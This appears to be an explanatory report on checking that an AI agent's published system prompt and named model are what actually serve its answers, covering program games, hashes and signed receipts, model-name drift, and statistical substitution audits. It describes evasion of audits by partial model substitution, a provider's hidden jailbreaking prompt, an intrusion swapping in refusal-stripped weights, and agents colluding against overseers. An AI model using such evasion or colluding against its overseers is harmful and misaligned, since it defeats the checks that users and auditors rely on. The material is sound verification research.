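# Verifying that a claimed system prompt and model version are what actually runs

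## What is claimed, and what has to be checked

An AI agent is a program that calls a language model to decide what to do and then does it, for instance by sending messages or spending money. The agent's operator, the person or firm that deploys it, writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the user's messages in the model's input. The model usually comes from a provider, a company that runs it on its own machines and sells access over the internet. An operator can publish the prompt and name the model to help other people or agents decide whether to deal with its agent. Verification means checking that the published prompt and the named model produced the answers those people and agents receive.

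### Games between programs

The reason to publish comes from a branch of game theory that studies games between programs. Its standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) presents it as a game between programmers who each decide whether to open private disk space to public use (cooperate) or keep it private (defect). Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does best by defecting while the other cooperates. If a is the payoff when both cooperate, d when both defect, c for defecting on a cooperator and b for cooperating with a defector, then c > a > d > b. Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. When the game is played once, mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices where neither player gains by switching alone.

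Tennenholtz then had the players hand in programs instead of choices. Each program can read the other's text before it acts. Suppose a player submits a program that cooperates if the other program's text is the same as its own and defects otherwise. When both players submit this program, the texts match and both earn a. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who deviated earns at most d. Since d is less than a, nobody gains by deviating, so cooperation is an equilibrium even though the game is played only once. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium and proved that programs can sustain any payoffs the players can jointly reach, provided each player gets at least as much as the others could hold that player down to.

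The program was older. According to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), four works describe it, the earliest by McAfee in 1984. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, found it independently and named it MIRROR. Howard imagined a tournament in which mutual cooperation earns each player 2 points and mutual defection earns each 1. When only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. If five MIRROR programs and five programs that always defect each play every other program once, each MIRROR scores 13 points and each defector scores 9.

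Exact matching is fragile, because one extra space in a program's text turns cooperation into defection. Later work replaced comparing texts with reasoning about them. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes programs that can cooperate without being identical and never cooperate with an opponent that defects. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) study a bounded version, DUPOC ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"), which searches for a formal proof, up to a fixed length, that the opponent will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none.

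### The text on show and the program that runs

All of these results assume that the text a program reads belongs to the program it is playing against. Tennenholtz's setting almost guarantees this, because both players send their programs to one shared computer, which compares the files and then executes those same files. In Critch and colleagues' notation, an agent is a function with a text attached to it, and the game runs each function on the other's text. The notation allows an agent's text and function to differ, so they stipulate that the attached text is "a valid copy of the agent's source code".

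Without that stipulation, the equilibrium no longer holds. Suppose each player chooses the text to show and the program to run separately. The opponent's action can depend only on the text, so running "defect" behind any text leaves that action unchanged and raises the player's own payoff, from a to c or from b to d. Both players therefore defect again. If the five open defectors in Howard's tournament were replaced by five impostors that show the MIRROR text but defect, each impostor would score 19 points, and each true MIRROR's score would fall from 13 to 8.

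DUPOC is also vulnerable. It is protected from exploitation because whatever it proves about its opponent is true, but if it is given a false text, it can find a valid proof about a program that is not playing. Howard touched on the same weakness when discussing the green-beard effect in biology, in which a gene both produces a visible label and disposes its bearer to help others with that label. Mutants can have the beard without helping. Howard's programs escape the problem because their label is the gene itself, whereas a published prompt is not guaranteed to be the one that is running.

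Economists reached a similar point by studying contracts. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1990), in *Observable Contracts*, showed that if players can hire delegates to play for them under contracts that everybody knows, any Pareto-optimal outcome (one that nobody can improve on without making somebody else worse off) can become the unique equilibrium. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, found that contracts outsiders cannot see commit nobody to anything in the standard case, where some contract solves the usual incentive problems between employer and delegate. The exception is that terms an employer adopts for other reasons can commit the delegate as a side effect. Something like this may hold for AI agents, since an operator who uses a popular model because switching would be expensive is to some degree stuck with how that model behaves. But this is little reason to trust a particular prompt,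 because prompts are very easy to change.

### An agent as a partly readable program

A language agent is a program with four parts. Its code assembles the input, calls the model and carries out whatever comes back. The system prompt gives the standing instructions. The weights are the learned numbers that, together with the serving code, determine how the model responds. The runtime inputs are the user's message, documents the code fetches, results from tools and notes saved from earlier sessions. Howard counted any data a program stores as part of the program, and by that rule an agent's saved notes are also part of its source.

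Operators can usually publish only part of the source, namely the code and the prompt. Most providers of leading models keep their weights secret, and released weights are numbers in which nobody can look up a rule such as "cooperate with those who cooperate". The runtime inputs do not exist until the interaction begins. Twitter's release of its ranking algorithm is an early example of partial publication. According to Fortune (2023), Elon Musk published the code but left out the weights of the model that powers it, and the researcher Daniel Kang thought there were good reasons for that, since the weights hold trade secrets and private data.

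A partial source tells a reader less than source code does in a program game. Suppose an agent's prompt contains the instruction to cooperate with any agent whose prompt contains the same instruction. The reader learns what the operator told the model to do, but must still judge how reliably the model follows its prompts. That depends on the model, so the same prompt on different weights amounts to a different program. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) lists things that can change a hosted system's behaviour, including its weights, one or more system prompts, the documents and tools it can draw on, misuse classifiers and safety filters, sampling settings, serving software, hardware and the routing of requests. Together these make up the served configuration. Outsiders cannot see it, and have only the answers, the documentation and whatever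 the provider chooses to attach to each reply.

The simplest disclosure is a statement from the owner. In *49* (2026), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Caspar Oesterheld, who works on program games at Carnegie Mellon University, gives the example of a charity that lets an AI system manage its donations. The charity could tell everyone "this is the source code that I'm using". That is a claimed source, a partial source known only from its owner's statement. It becomes an observed source when the other party has evidence beyond the owner's word that it is the one running. Users of ordinary software also have to rely on the owner's word. Apple tells users that it cannot read their messages in transit, but according to the blog Educated Guesswork, that guarantee depends on the app behaving as advertised, which means trusting the vendor.

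Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) formalize the difference in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. In their model, a program receives a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's text. The belief assigns a probability to each program the opponent might have submitted, and a "transparency map" determines which belief each actual program produces. If the map always puts probability 1 on the true program, the players are in Tennenholtz's game. If it produces the same belief whatever the opponent submitted, they are in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. Unverified disclosure is near this uninformative end whenever lying is easy, because an operator can post the same text whatever program it runs. A check is useful to the extent that it makes the reader's belief depend on what is really running. In Duclaux and colleagues' experiments on the Prisoner's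 Dilemma, more transparency led to more cooperation. They regard this as a hazard as much as a benefit, since the cooperating agents might be colluding against the people who oversee them.

### Five links from the claim to the answer

To turn a claimed prompt and model into an observed one, a verifier has to establish five separate things.

1. The disclosed prompt is in the model's input. An operator can publish one prompt and send another, or send the published one followed by a private paragraph that cancels it. The provider may also add instructions of its own. Finding the disclosed text in the input is therefore only half the job; the verifier also wants to know what else is there.

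2. The named weights are loaded. The typical failure is model substitution: somebody answers requests with a cheaper or older model than the one named, either on all requests or on a fraction of them. The operator may be as much a victim of this as anyone else, having paid the provider for the better model.

3. The serving settings are as stated. These include the precision to which the server rounds the weights, the chat template that turns a conversation into the single string the model reads, the sampling settings that control randomness, and any filter that blocks or rewrites text. Correct weights under a different template or a coarser rounding can give different answers.

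4. This answer came from that computation. A correctly configured server proves little if the reply came from somewhere else, or if the agent's code altered the model's answer before passing it on. For an agent that acts, the link has to extend to the action: a model may write "cooperate" while the code around it sends "defect".

5. All of it holds at the time of the interaction. A check made on Monday does not cover Tuesday, and a check made from an auditor's account may not cover anybody else's.

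A link can break without bad faith. Ristea and Mavroudis treat routine maintenance as the baseline case, in which providers change filters, software and weights under an unchanged name, or serve different configurations to different regions and user groups during a staged rollout. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic, and the company withdrew it within four days. The model was called GPT-4o throughout, and researchers who had evaluated it a few days earlier could not tell whether their findings still applied. An operator who truthfully named GPT-4o that month would not have told readers which version was running.

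The links are also independent of one another. Even excellent evidence about the weights doesn't show what the prompt is, and the prompt may contain the condition of a conditional cooperator (a program that cooperates only if what it learns of the other program meets its condition). A verifier should also ask whom each piece of evidence guards against. An operator that rents its model controls the prompt and the agent's code, while the provider controls the weights and most of the settings. Evidence from the provider may therefore guard well against a lying operator but not at all against a lying provider.

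### Hashes, commitments and signatures

Several of the checks rely on tools from cryptography. One is the hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, 256 bits long in the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one bit of the file gives a different one, and for a sound hash function nobody knows how to make two files with the same hash. Two parties can therefore check that they have the same model weights, which may fill hundreds of gigabytes, by comparing one line of text. Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, already identifies each version by a hash of its content. Ristea and Mavroudis contrast this with a model's public name, which routes a request to a service but doesn't specify what the service will run.

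Matching hashes prove that two files are identical, but not which file a remote machine has loaded, so an operator can publish the correct hash of one prompt while running another. Saving the same weights in a different file format also changes the hash, so the parties have to agree in advance on exactly which bytes to hash.

A commitment uses a hash to fix data that its owner wants to keep hidden. The owner publishes the hash and can reveal the data later. Anyone can then recompute the hash to check that the data hasn't changed. A hash alone may not hide a short text such as a prompt, because a reader could hash guesses until one matched. The owner therefore adds a long random number to the data before hashing and reveals both together. A provider can commit to secret weights in this way and be held to them without publishing them. If the owner hashes a large file in pieces and then hashes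 those hashes together in a tree, they can reveal one piece and show that it belongs to the committed file.

A digital signature lets anyone with the signer's public key confirm that the holder of the matching private key signed a message and that nobody has altered it since. It does not show that the message is true. A provider could sign a false statement about its model, though it could not easily disown the statement afterwards. The verifier also has to know whose key it is, usually from a certificate, which is a signature on the public key by somebody the verifier already trusts, such as a chip manufacturer. Because anyone can replay an old signed message, a careful verifier sends a fresh random number, called a nonce, and accepts only a signed reply that contains it.

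Together, these tools could produce a single signed message containing the hash of the weights, the hash of the prompt, the settings, the request with its nonce, and the answer. The message would cover all five links, and nobody could alter it unnoticed. It would still be only a claim if the operator or provider could sign whatever it liked.

### The means of checking

Some methods need little or nothing from the provider. Provider metadata, such as model names, dated versions and identifiers returned with each answer, is easy to read but only as reliable as the provider. In a statistical audit, a tester sends many queries and judges whether the answers could plausibly have come from the named model. The tester accepts some false-alarm rate (the chance of flagging an endpoint that does run the named model) to gain power (the chance of catching one that doesn't). Anyone who holds the weights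 can use re-execution, which means running the same input again and comparing the result with the answer received. To test a published prompt, an investigator compares the agent's behavior with that of the same model under that prompt, or tries to extract the hidden text from the agent.

Other methods need the provider to build something. A trusted execution environment is a part of a chip that isolates a program from the machine's owner. It can produce a remote attestation, which is a signed report of the hash of the software loaded there. *A quick look at zero-knowledge proofs* (Bernstein and Gregory, 2026) explains that a zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that it has a solution to a problem without showing the solution. For a model, such a proof can show that committed weights gave a particular answer while the weights stay secret. Kang told Fortune that with such a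 proof, auditors could tell with certainty that Twitter had run its ranking algorithm without manipulation, even though the weights stayed private.

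## What model names, dated versions and provider metadata establish

Provider metadata is the easiest evidence to collect because it arrives with every answer. A program that uses a hosted model sends a request through the provider's API, the interface other programs use to reach the model. The request includes a model name, such as gpt-4o, which selects one of the provider's services. The reply contains the generated text, the name of the model the provider says produced it, and sometimes a few technical fields. An outside party dealing with an agent usually sees neither name, because both pass between the provider and the agent's operator.

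### Resolution and bound claims

Ristea and Mavroudis define when a name identifies a system. Let I be a set of identifiers, such as model names, and S the set of possible served configurations. A resolution r maps each identifier in I to a configuration in S, or to ⊥ if the identifier reaches no configuration. A hosted service may treat callers differently, so they write r(i; c) for the configuration that identifier i reaches on occasion c, where c includes the time, the user, the region and the path the request takes. A context C is a set of occasions, for example all requests from one country in March. The resolution is stable for i over C if r(i; c) is the same configuration for every c in C. It is unstable if i reaches two materially different configurations within C.

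Whether a name is stable depends on how long, and for whom, it must keep referring to the same thing. A Git branch name may be stable for an afternoon but not for a year, because developers keep moving it to newer versions of the code. A hash of the content is stable in any context.

A claim about the system named i, for use in context C, is bound if i resolves to a configuration and that resolution is stable over C. An unbound claim may still be true. Suppose researchers correctly measure how often a model obeys an instruction to cooperate, and the provider then moves the name to a new model. Their result remains correct for the configuration they tested, but the name no longer leads to it. Likewise, a reader who learns which model an agent uses can apply other people's findings about that model only if the name, when the agent uses it, resolves to the configuration those people studied.

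### Moving names and fixed ones

Many model names are aliases that providers deliberately switch from one model to another. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, compared nine companies that sell access to their own models. One of them, DeepSeek, has offered the name deepseek-chat since May 2024 while changing the model behind it across ten documented releases in nineteen months. OpenAI's chat-latest similarly follows the model that ChatGPT's paying users get, and OpenAI updated it on 7 October 2026. Neither company hides this, but an operator who names such an alias has disclosed little more than the brand of the model. All nine companies also offer dated or otherwise versioned names, but only two publish a list of the version each alias currently points to.

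Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* is unusually explicit in promising that each model ID maps to one fixed snapshot and that new weights always get a new ID. The promise does not cover the request router, the safety classifiers or the sampling logic, which Anthropic may change at any time. Anthropic acknowledges that such changes occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour. A customer who pins a model ID therefore has Anthropic's word that the weights are fixed, but no such assurance about the rest of the served configuration.

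Even an accurate model name may not identify the exact weights. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a setup guide for a widely used serving program, lists two sets of weights under that name, the launch release of September 2026 and an update of 17 October. Both use the same architecture, configuration file, tokenizer (the component that splits text into the units a model reads) and serving command. DeepSeek reports that the update raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, from 31.2 to 42.3. If an operator discloses only the name "DeepSeek V4.1 Flash", it is unclear which set the agent uses, but a hash of the weights would identify it.

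The same model name can also refer to different systems at different hosts. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure cloud applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, while OpenAI's own API does not. Together AI states the numerical precision at which it serves the open model gpt-oss-120b, but Groq serves the same weights without stating the precision.

*The name is not the model* (2026), a single-author study on the forum LessWrong, measured how much such differences can matter. The author sent 100 harmful requests to gemini-3.1-pro-preview both directly through Google and through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers. Both requests in each pair went out at the same time, with the same system prompt and settings. By the median verdict of eleven grading models, OpenRouter's responses complied with 57% of the requests and Google's with 12%. The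 author then made OpenRouter use each of two backends that it labels as Google's. Both returned the same dated version string, but one complied with roughly 27% of the requests and the other with a few percent.

The study does not establish why the two backends differed. The cause could be different weights, a hidden system prompt or a different policy layer. On one route, some refusals cited a numbered rule that was not in the author's prompt, so either the model invented the rule or some layer the author could not see had added it. The results come from one model name and a small set of prompts, and individual outcomes were noisy, with 36 of 100 decisions to comply or refuse flipping between two runs through OpenRouter. But the overall rate was 57% both times, and the gap between the two backends persisted when the author repeated 20 prompts five times each.

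### The system_fingerprint test

For a time, OpenAI's API returned a field called system_fingerprint, which was more specific than a model name. OpenAI described it as identifying the backend configuration that served the request. Microsoft, which also sells OpenAI's models, tells developers to use the field "to monitor changes in the backend".

Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether the field could serve as a stable reference. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026 they sent 69,600 requests to six OpenAI model names, in batches of 100 identical requests. They used the same prompt, random seed, account and network address throughout and set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so any variation in the field had to come from OpenAI's side.

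| Model name requested | Share of the commonest fingerprint | Distinct fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

The chance that two randomly chosen requests to the same model name have the same fingerprint is at most the share of that name's most common fingerprint. This limit is 7.2% for gpt-4.1 and 18.8% for the most stable name. A user who treated every new fingerprint as a sign of a new model would have raised an alarm almost constantly, even for the dated names that developers use because they expect them not to change.

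Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that the field is not a stable reference. The figures support this, but they do not show that OpenAI changed any weights. The value may also depend on serving software, hardware and other settings, and OpenAI has not published what it means. Machines with identical weights but different software versions could produce the same pattern. The test therefore leaves open whether the dated names were unstable as defined, since the definition requires materially different configurations. A constant value would not have proved much either, because OpenAI writes the field and could return the same string whatever it ran.

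The `system_fingerprint` field gave some evidence of which version an alias pointed to. The alias gpt-4o shared 121 fingerprints with gpt-4o-2024-08-06 and none with the other two dated versions, which agrees with OpenAI's documentation that the alias pointed to the August version at the time. OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated, and its newer Responses API does not return it.

### From a published evaluation to the system in service

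Even if a model name were stable, a reader would still need to know that it refers to the system that was tested. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* (2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, reviewed the public documentation of 13 providers, seven that develop models and six that host them, to see whether an outsider could connect a published safety evaluation to the system users reach. That requires a versioned name for the model the developer evaluated, a served-version identifier visible in the API, and a clear account of which changes trigger a new evaluation. None of the 13 met all three requirements. The review also probed live systems and found that behaviour varied with the language of the request, with the endpoint serving DeepSeek V3, and over time. Because no public information tied these systems to a particular evaluated version, the review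 could not determine what caused the differences.

Abraham and Bucknall reached the same result for their nine companies. They found that a lack of testing does not explain the gap, since seven of the nine publish quantitative safety results. In its forty-page GPT-5 report, for example, OpenAI gives scores for systems it calls gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking but does not explain how those names correspond to gpt-5-2025-08-07, a version offered in the API. Only Anthropic names a fixed version that customers can call, but some of its dangerous-capability figures are maxima over several internal versions. One person did the scoring from public documents and ordinary API access, and a co-author audited the evidence. The counts therefore cover only what outsiders can find out, and companies may keep much better records internally.

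Replicate, a hosting company, comes closest to providing a real reference because it identifies each deployment by a hash of its content and keeps old versions available. But a customer has only Replicate's word that its machines load the files behind that hash, so recording the hash does not let an evaluator later verify that the served model is bit-identical to the one evaluated, as Abraham and Bucknall hold. The hash does keep an honest host from accidentally confusing two versions. Contracts may limit outsiders' own tests, since six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking, either expressly or through clauses on competing products that could extend to it.

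### Announced rerouting and disclosed fallback

In September 2026, DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash, retired the older V4 Flash, and temporarily pointed the old name, deepseek-v4-flash, to the new model (DeepSeek, 2026). It also announced that from 14 September, requests for its flagship, V4 Pro, would go to V4.1 Flash at the cheaper model's price until V4.1 Pro was ready. Users objected to losing V4 Pro. On 11 September, DeepSeek decided to keep serving V4 Pro at its existing price, according to *DeepSeek将继续提供V4 Pro API调用服务* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Yotta Labs (2026), a cloud company, confirms that DeepSeek reversed the plan before it took effect.

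The change to the Flash names went ahead. An agent whose code requested deepseek-v4-flash kept working without an edit, but it now ran on a model with a new architecture. If its operator had published the code and prompt, both would still have been accurate, but only a reader who also followed DeepSeek's announcements would have known that the model had changed.

Fallback can change the model from one request to the next. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has safety classifiers that decline some requests, for example on cybersecurity or biology, and a developer can have the API retry a declined request on another model, such as Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that the model field of the reply then names the model that produced the returned answer, a marker in the text shows where one model took over from the other, and a usage record lists every attempt. If a classifier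 intervenes partway through a streamed answer, the start of the stream has already named Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 continues from the partial text, so one answer comes from two models. The API may then send the rest of the conversation straight to Opus 4.8 for about an hour. In Anthropic's own apps, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the switch happens by default, with a notice and a label naming the model that answered.

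This metadata is much more useful than a fingerprint of unknown meaning, but it goes to the operator, and the agent's counterparty learns of the switch only if the operator passes it on. Anthropic warns that harmless cybersecurity work can set off the classifier, so the counterparty could in principle word a message to switch the agent to the fallback model. An operator who discloses a model name should therefore also disclose the fallback setting.

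According to Fortune (2026), Fable 5's launch documentation disclosed that Anthropic would limit the model's effectiveness on requests about developing frontier language models, and that users would not see when this happened. Someone who knew the policy therefore still could not tell whether it had affected a given answer. Anthropic estimated that the measure affected 0.03% of traffic. After criticism, the company announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, in a statement that appeared on software developer Simon Willison's weblog.

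### The Prime Intellect intrusion

Prime Intellect rents out computing power and sells access to open-weight models on its own servers. According to its *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026*, an intruder replaced a deployment behind its DeepSeek V4.1 Flash endpoint at 01:24 UTC on 8 November. The replacement answered requests for a little over 53 hours, until 06:35 UTC on 10 November. It was a publicly available "abliterated" copy of the same model, meaning somebody had modified the weights to reduce or remove refusals. The intruder left the chat template, tokenizer and serving configuration unchanged.

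Prime Intellect tested the modified weights afterwards. They did as well as the originals on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and on τ-bench, which tests agents that use tools to serve customers, but they refused far fewer harmful requests. On JailbreakBench, refusals dropped from 98 of 100 requests to 1. On StrongREJECT they dropped from 304 of 313 to 2, and on HarmBench from 198 of 240 to none.

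A customer who monitored only the quality of ordinary answers would probably not have noticed the swap. The metadata would not have helped either, because the serving configuration was unchanged and replies presumably still carried the DeepSeek name. Prime Intellect did not intend to deceive anyone, but a model's name in a reply records at best what the provider believes it is running. Comparing the hash of the weights in use with the hash of DeepSeek's release would have exposed the swap, but only if someone had hashed the files the servers had actually loaded.

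The copy kept its abilities but lost a disposition, which is a warning for anyone who relies on an agent's dispositions. Weights that made an agent less faithful to a cooperative prompt might likewise pass every capability test, so a useful test has to cover the behaviour the other party relies on. Checking afterwards was also hard, because Prime Intellect does not log requests and so could not review the answers itself. It contacted the affected customers and advised those who depended on the model's refusals to review their outputs from the period. It found no evidence that the intruder had recorded prompts or answers, or had reached its other clusters.

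### Signed receipts

Ordinary metadata also gives a deceived customer little evidence, since the provider can later dispute what it sent. Flores (2026), in *The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register*, proposes that providers sign their replies. The paper is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the body that develops internet standards. Under the proposal, the client includes a nonce in its request, and the provider returns a signature covering the model name, its own identity, the nonce, the time, a hash of the request it received and the exact bytes of the answer. A separate signed register lists each provider's authorised servers and public keys. It also records whether the provider has committed to signing everything, in which case a missing signature is a warning. The scheme follows the one that lets mail servers check whether an email comes from the domain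 it names.

Without the hash of the request, an intermediary could replace the client's request with its own, forward the client's nonce, and return a validly signed answer to a question the client never asked. The hash could also help an agent's counterparty, because a request normally includes the system prompt. An operator who handed over the complete request and the receipt could show that the provider had received this prompt and returned this answer. If the provider is honest, this is good evidence even if the operator might lie. However, the operator must reveal everything else in the request, including any private notes. The evidence also doesn't cover instructions that the provider adds after receiving the request, or what the agent's code does with the answer.

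The signature proves much less if the provider is lying. Flores concedes that a valid signature shows only who named the model, not which model ran. The receipt is weaker still when the signed name covers several variants, because it then establishes only that one of them answered. An intrusion like the one at Prime Intellect could also yield valid receipts if the signing software copied the model name from an unchanged configuration. A hardware-signed report, by contrast, contains a measurement of the software that the chip loaded.

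The receipts become useful if a customer later finds by other means, such as a statistical audit, that a cheaper model had been answering, because they prove that the provider claimed to be using the more expensive one.

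## Detecting a different model from what an endpoint returns

A model's replies can provide evidence that a receipt names the wrong model. In a statistical audit, the auditor usually sends a few hundred requests to an endpoint, the address at which a provider serves a model, and checks the replies against a trusted copy of the named model. The provider does not have to cooperate or know about the audit.

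### The audit as a hypothesis test

Language models generate text partly at random, so two runs of the same model on the same prompt often differ, and a single answer rarely shows which model produced it. The auditor has to compare probability distributions over answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a hypothesis test. Let P(y|x) be the probability that the named model gives answer y to prompt x, and Q(y|x) the same probability for whatever the endpoint runs. The null hypothesis, H0, is that P and Q are equal on the prompts the auditor draws from. The alternative, H1, is that they differ on some of those prompts.

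The auditor computes a single number from the answers, the test statistic, and rejects H0, the hypothesis that the endpoint runs the claimed model, if the statistic exceeds a threshold. The threshold is set so that an honest endpoint would exceed it in only, say, 5% of audits, which is the false-alarm rate. A passed audit is good evidence for H0 only if the audit also had high power, meaning a high probability of rejecting H0 when the endpoint runs a different model. An audit that never rejects H0 has a false-alarm rate of zero but can't detect a different model.

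If a provider sends a fraction ρ of requests to a substitute with distribution R, the endpoint's distribution becomes the mixture Q = (1 − ρ)P + ρR. Q gets closer to P as ρ shrinks.

The operator of an agent can run such an audit on its own provider, but the agent's counterparty sees only a handful of messages, which the agent's code may have edited. The counterparty could audit the provider from its own account, but the result might not hold for the operator's account.

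### Model equality testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, introduced the approach that later audits build on or compare themselves with. They draw a sample of answers from a trusted copy of the model and another from the endpoint, and estimate the distance between the two distributions. Their distance is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2·E[k(y, z)]

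Here y and y′ are two independent answers from the trusted copy, z and z′ are two from the endpoint, and E is the average. The function k, called a kernel, measures how alike two answers are. Gao and colleagues got the best results with a simple kernel that counts the positions where two answers have the same token. If both sources have the same distribution, answers from different sources are on average as alike as answers from the same source, and the MMD is zero. With several prompts, the auditor compares only answers to the same prompt and averages the results.

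Suppose the prompt asks for a colour and each answer is one token. The trusted copy returns red, red, red, blue, and the endpoint returns red, blue, blue, blue. Within each sample, three of the six pairs of answers match, an average of 0.5. Of the 16 pairs that take one answer from each sample, six match, an average of 0.375. The estimated MMD is 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.375 = 0.25.

A permutation test shows whether a distance of 0.25 is large. If both samples came from the same distribution, the labels "trusted" and "endpoint" would be arbitrary, so the auditor recomputes the distance for each of the 70 ways to split the eight answers into two groups of four. The p-value is the share of splits that give a distance at least as large as the real one. Here that is 34/70, or about 0.49, so the auditor has no reason to reject H0. With 20 answers from each source in the same proportions, 15 to 5 and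 5 to 15, the p-value falls to about 0.004 and the auditor would reject H0.

Gao and colleagues tested the method on 25 prompts, with ten answers of up to 50 tokens per prompt. Against quantized models, which use coarser rounding, and models with a hidden watermark, the median power was 77.4% at a 5% false-alarm rate. The test always caught 8-bit rounding of the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, but its power was 79% for Llama-3 8B and hardly better than chance for Llama-3.1 8B (8%) and Gemma-2 9B (6%). Replacing the whole model was much easier to detect, with 100% power for every pair of different models except some within the Llama family, where it was about 75%.

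The kernel also misses some differences between models because it compares one position at a time. For example, the MMD is zero between a model that answers "heads heads" and "tails tails" equally often and one that answers "heads tails" and "tails heads" equally often. Gao and colleagues accept this limitation because kernels that can distinguish all distributions need far more samples.

*Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?* audited 31 commercial endpoints serving four Llama models in the summer of 2024. To be fair to providers, it flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of the published weights at both full and 16-bit precision. It flagged 11 endpoints, and each audit cost less than a dollar. On one set of prompts, Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was as far from the published model as GPT-3.5-Turbo is. That does not show that Perplexity used another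 model, since different sampling settings also change the distribution of answers, and Perplexity's answers looked less varied than the reference. The test checks whether the whole served configuration behaves as expected, but cannot identify which part is responsible for a difference.

### Ranking each answer against the reference model

Asking the same question ten times uses up queries and looks odd to a provider. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) instead send each of 100 prompts to the endpoint once and generate 100 answers to each prompt with a local copy of the model. To score an answer, they find each token's position in the local model's list of next tokens, ordered from most to least likely, and average the logarithms of those positions. The endpoint's answer gets a rank r, the share of the 100 local answers that score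 lower, with ties broken at random.

If the endpoint runs the same model, its answer is just one more draw from the same distribution and is equally likely to land anywhere among the local ones. Over many prompts, the ranks should spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far they depart from that. With n ranks sorted from smallest to largest, r₁ to rₙ, it is

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²

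Four evenly spaced ranks, 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, give the minimum Cramér–von Mises statistic of about 0.02. Ranks of 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 give 0.61, because the endpoint's answers consistently rank among those least typical of the local model.

Zhu and colleagues report the test's power averaged over all substitution rates from 0 to 100%. The average was 0.86 to 0.90 when a provider secretly added a jailbreaking system prompt, which tells the model to ignore its usual restrictions. For checking disclosed prompts, this means that a hidden instruction that strong can be detected from ordinary answers. The average was 0.39 to 0.64 for models rounded to 4 bits and 0.05 to 0.13 for 8-bit versions. The test mostly failed on the 8-bit versions, and the MMD test did little better.

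The rank test was less sensitive to trivial differences, though. On one live endpoint for Mistral 7B, the MMD test raised an alarm every time, while the rank test seldom did. The cause was a missing space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. Restoring the space lowered the MMD test's alarm rate to 0.21.

### Where the tests lose their power

Cai and colleagues tested the available detection methods against a provider that wants to avoid being caught. One method is to train a classifier to recognise a model's style. In earlier work, such classifiers told different models apart with about 98% accuracy, and larger and smaller models of one series with about 80%. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish each of four models from its 8-bit version, using 10,000 training examples per version. Accuracy stayed between 48.7% and 51.7%, where guessing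 would give 50%.

Asking the model who it is works no better. Models usually know their family name and developer, but they answered direct questions about their size or precision correctly less than 5% of the time. A system prompt can also easily fake the answer. When Cai and colleagues used one to tell Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models that they were LLaMA, made by Meta, the models mostly went along with it, although some occasionally contradicted it. Standard benchmarks were not much help either. Llama-3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%.

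The equality test also failed when the two versions were mixed. When the 8-bit version of a 70B Llama model answered 20% of the requests, the test's power fell to about 0.05, its false-alarm rate. The loss is this steep because, under the MMD formula, if the endpoint swaps a fraction ρ of its answers, the distance between Q and P is ρ² times the distance between the substitute and the named model. Swapping 20% of the answers therefore leaves 4% of that distance, and swapping 10% leaves 1%.

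Some APIs return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to its chosen token and sometimes to the most likely alternatives. They carry much more information than the text, and Cai and colleagues consider them the strongest signal available without special hardware. But the same weights gave different values under different versions of the serving software and on two kinds of Nvidia chip, the H100 and A100. Even with randomness switched off, the text that commercial APIs returned for 100 prompts never exactly matched the text generated locally, so a test requiring identical output would have flagged every API, including any that ran the claimed model.

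### API-TAIL: counting the answers that do not fit

The tests so far compare an endpoint with one reference setup. Honest providers choose their own temperature, add repetition penalties or insert a default system prompt, often without documenting it. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) therefore tests whether any legitimate way of serving the model could explain the answers. The test relies on a changed setting shifting all the answers a little, whereas a substitute model used for only some requests leaves most answers unchanged and makes a few very unusual.

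The auditor sends 200 different prompts and collects one answer to each. The auditor then runs the named model's weights over the returned text, without generating new answers, to compute the probability the model would have given each token.

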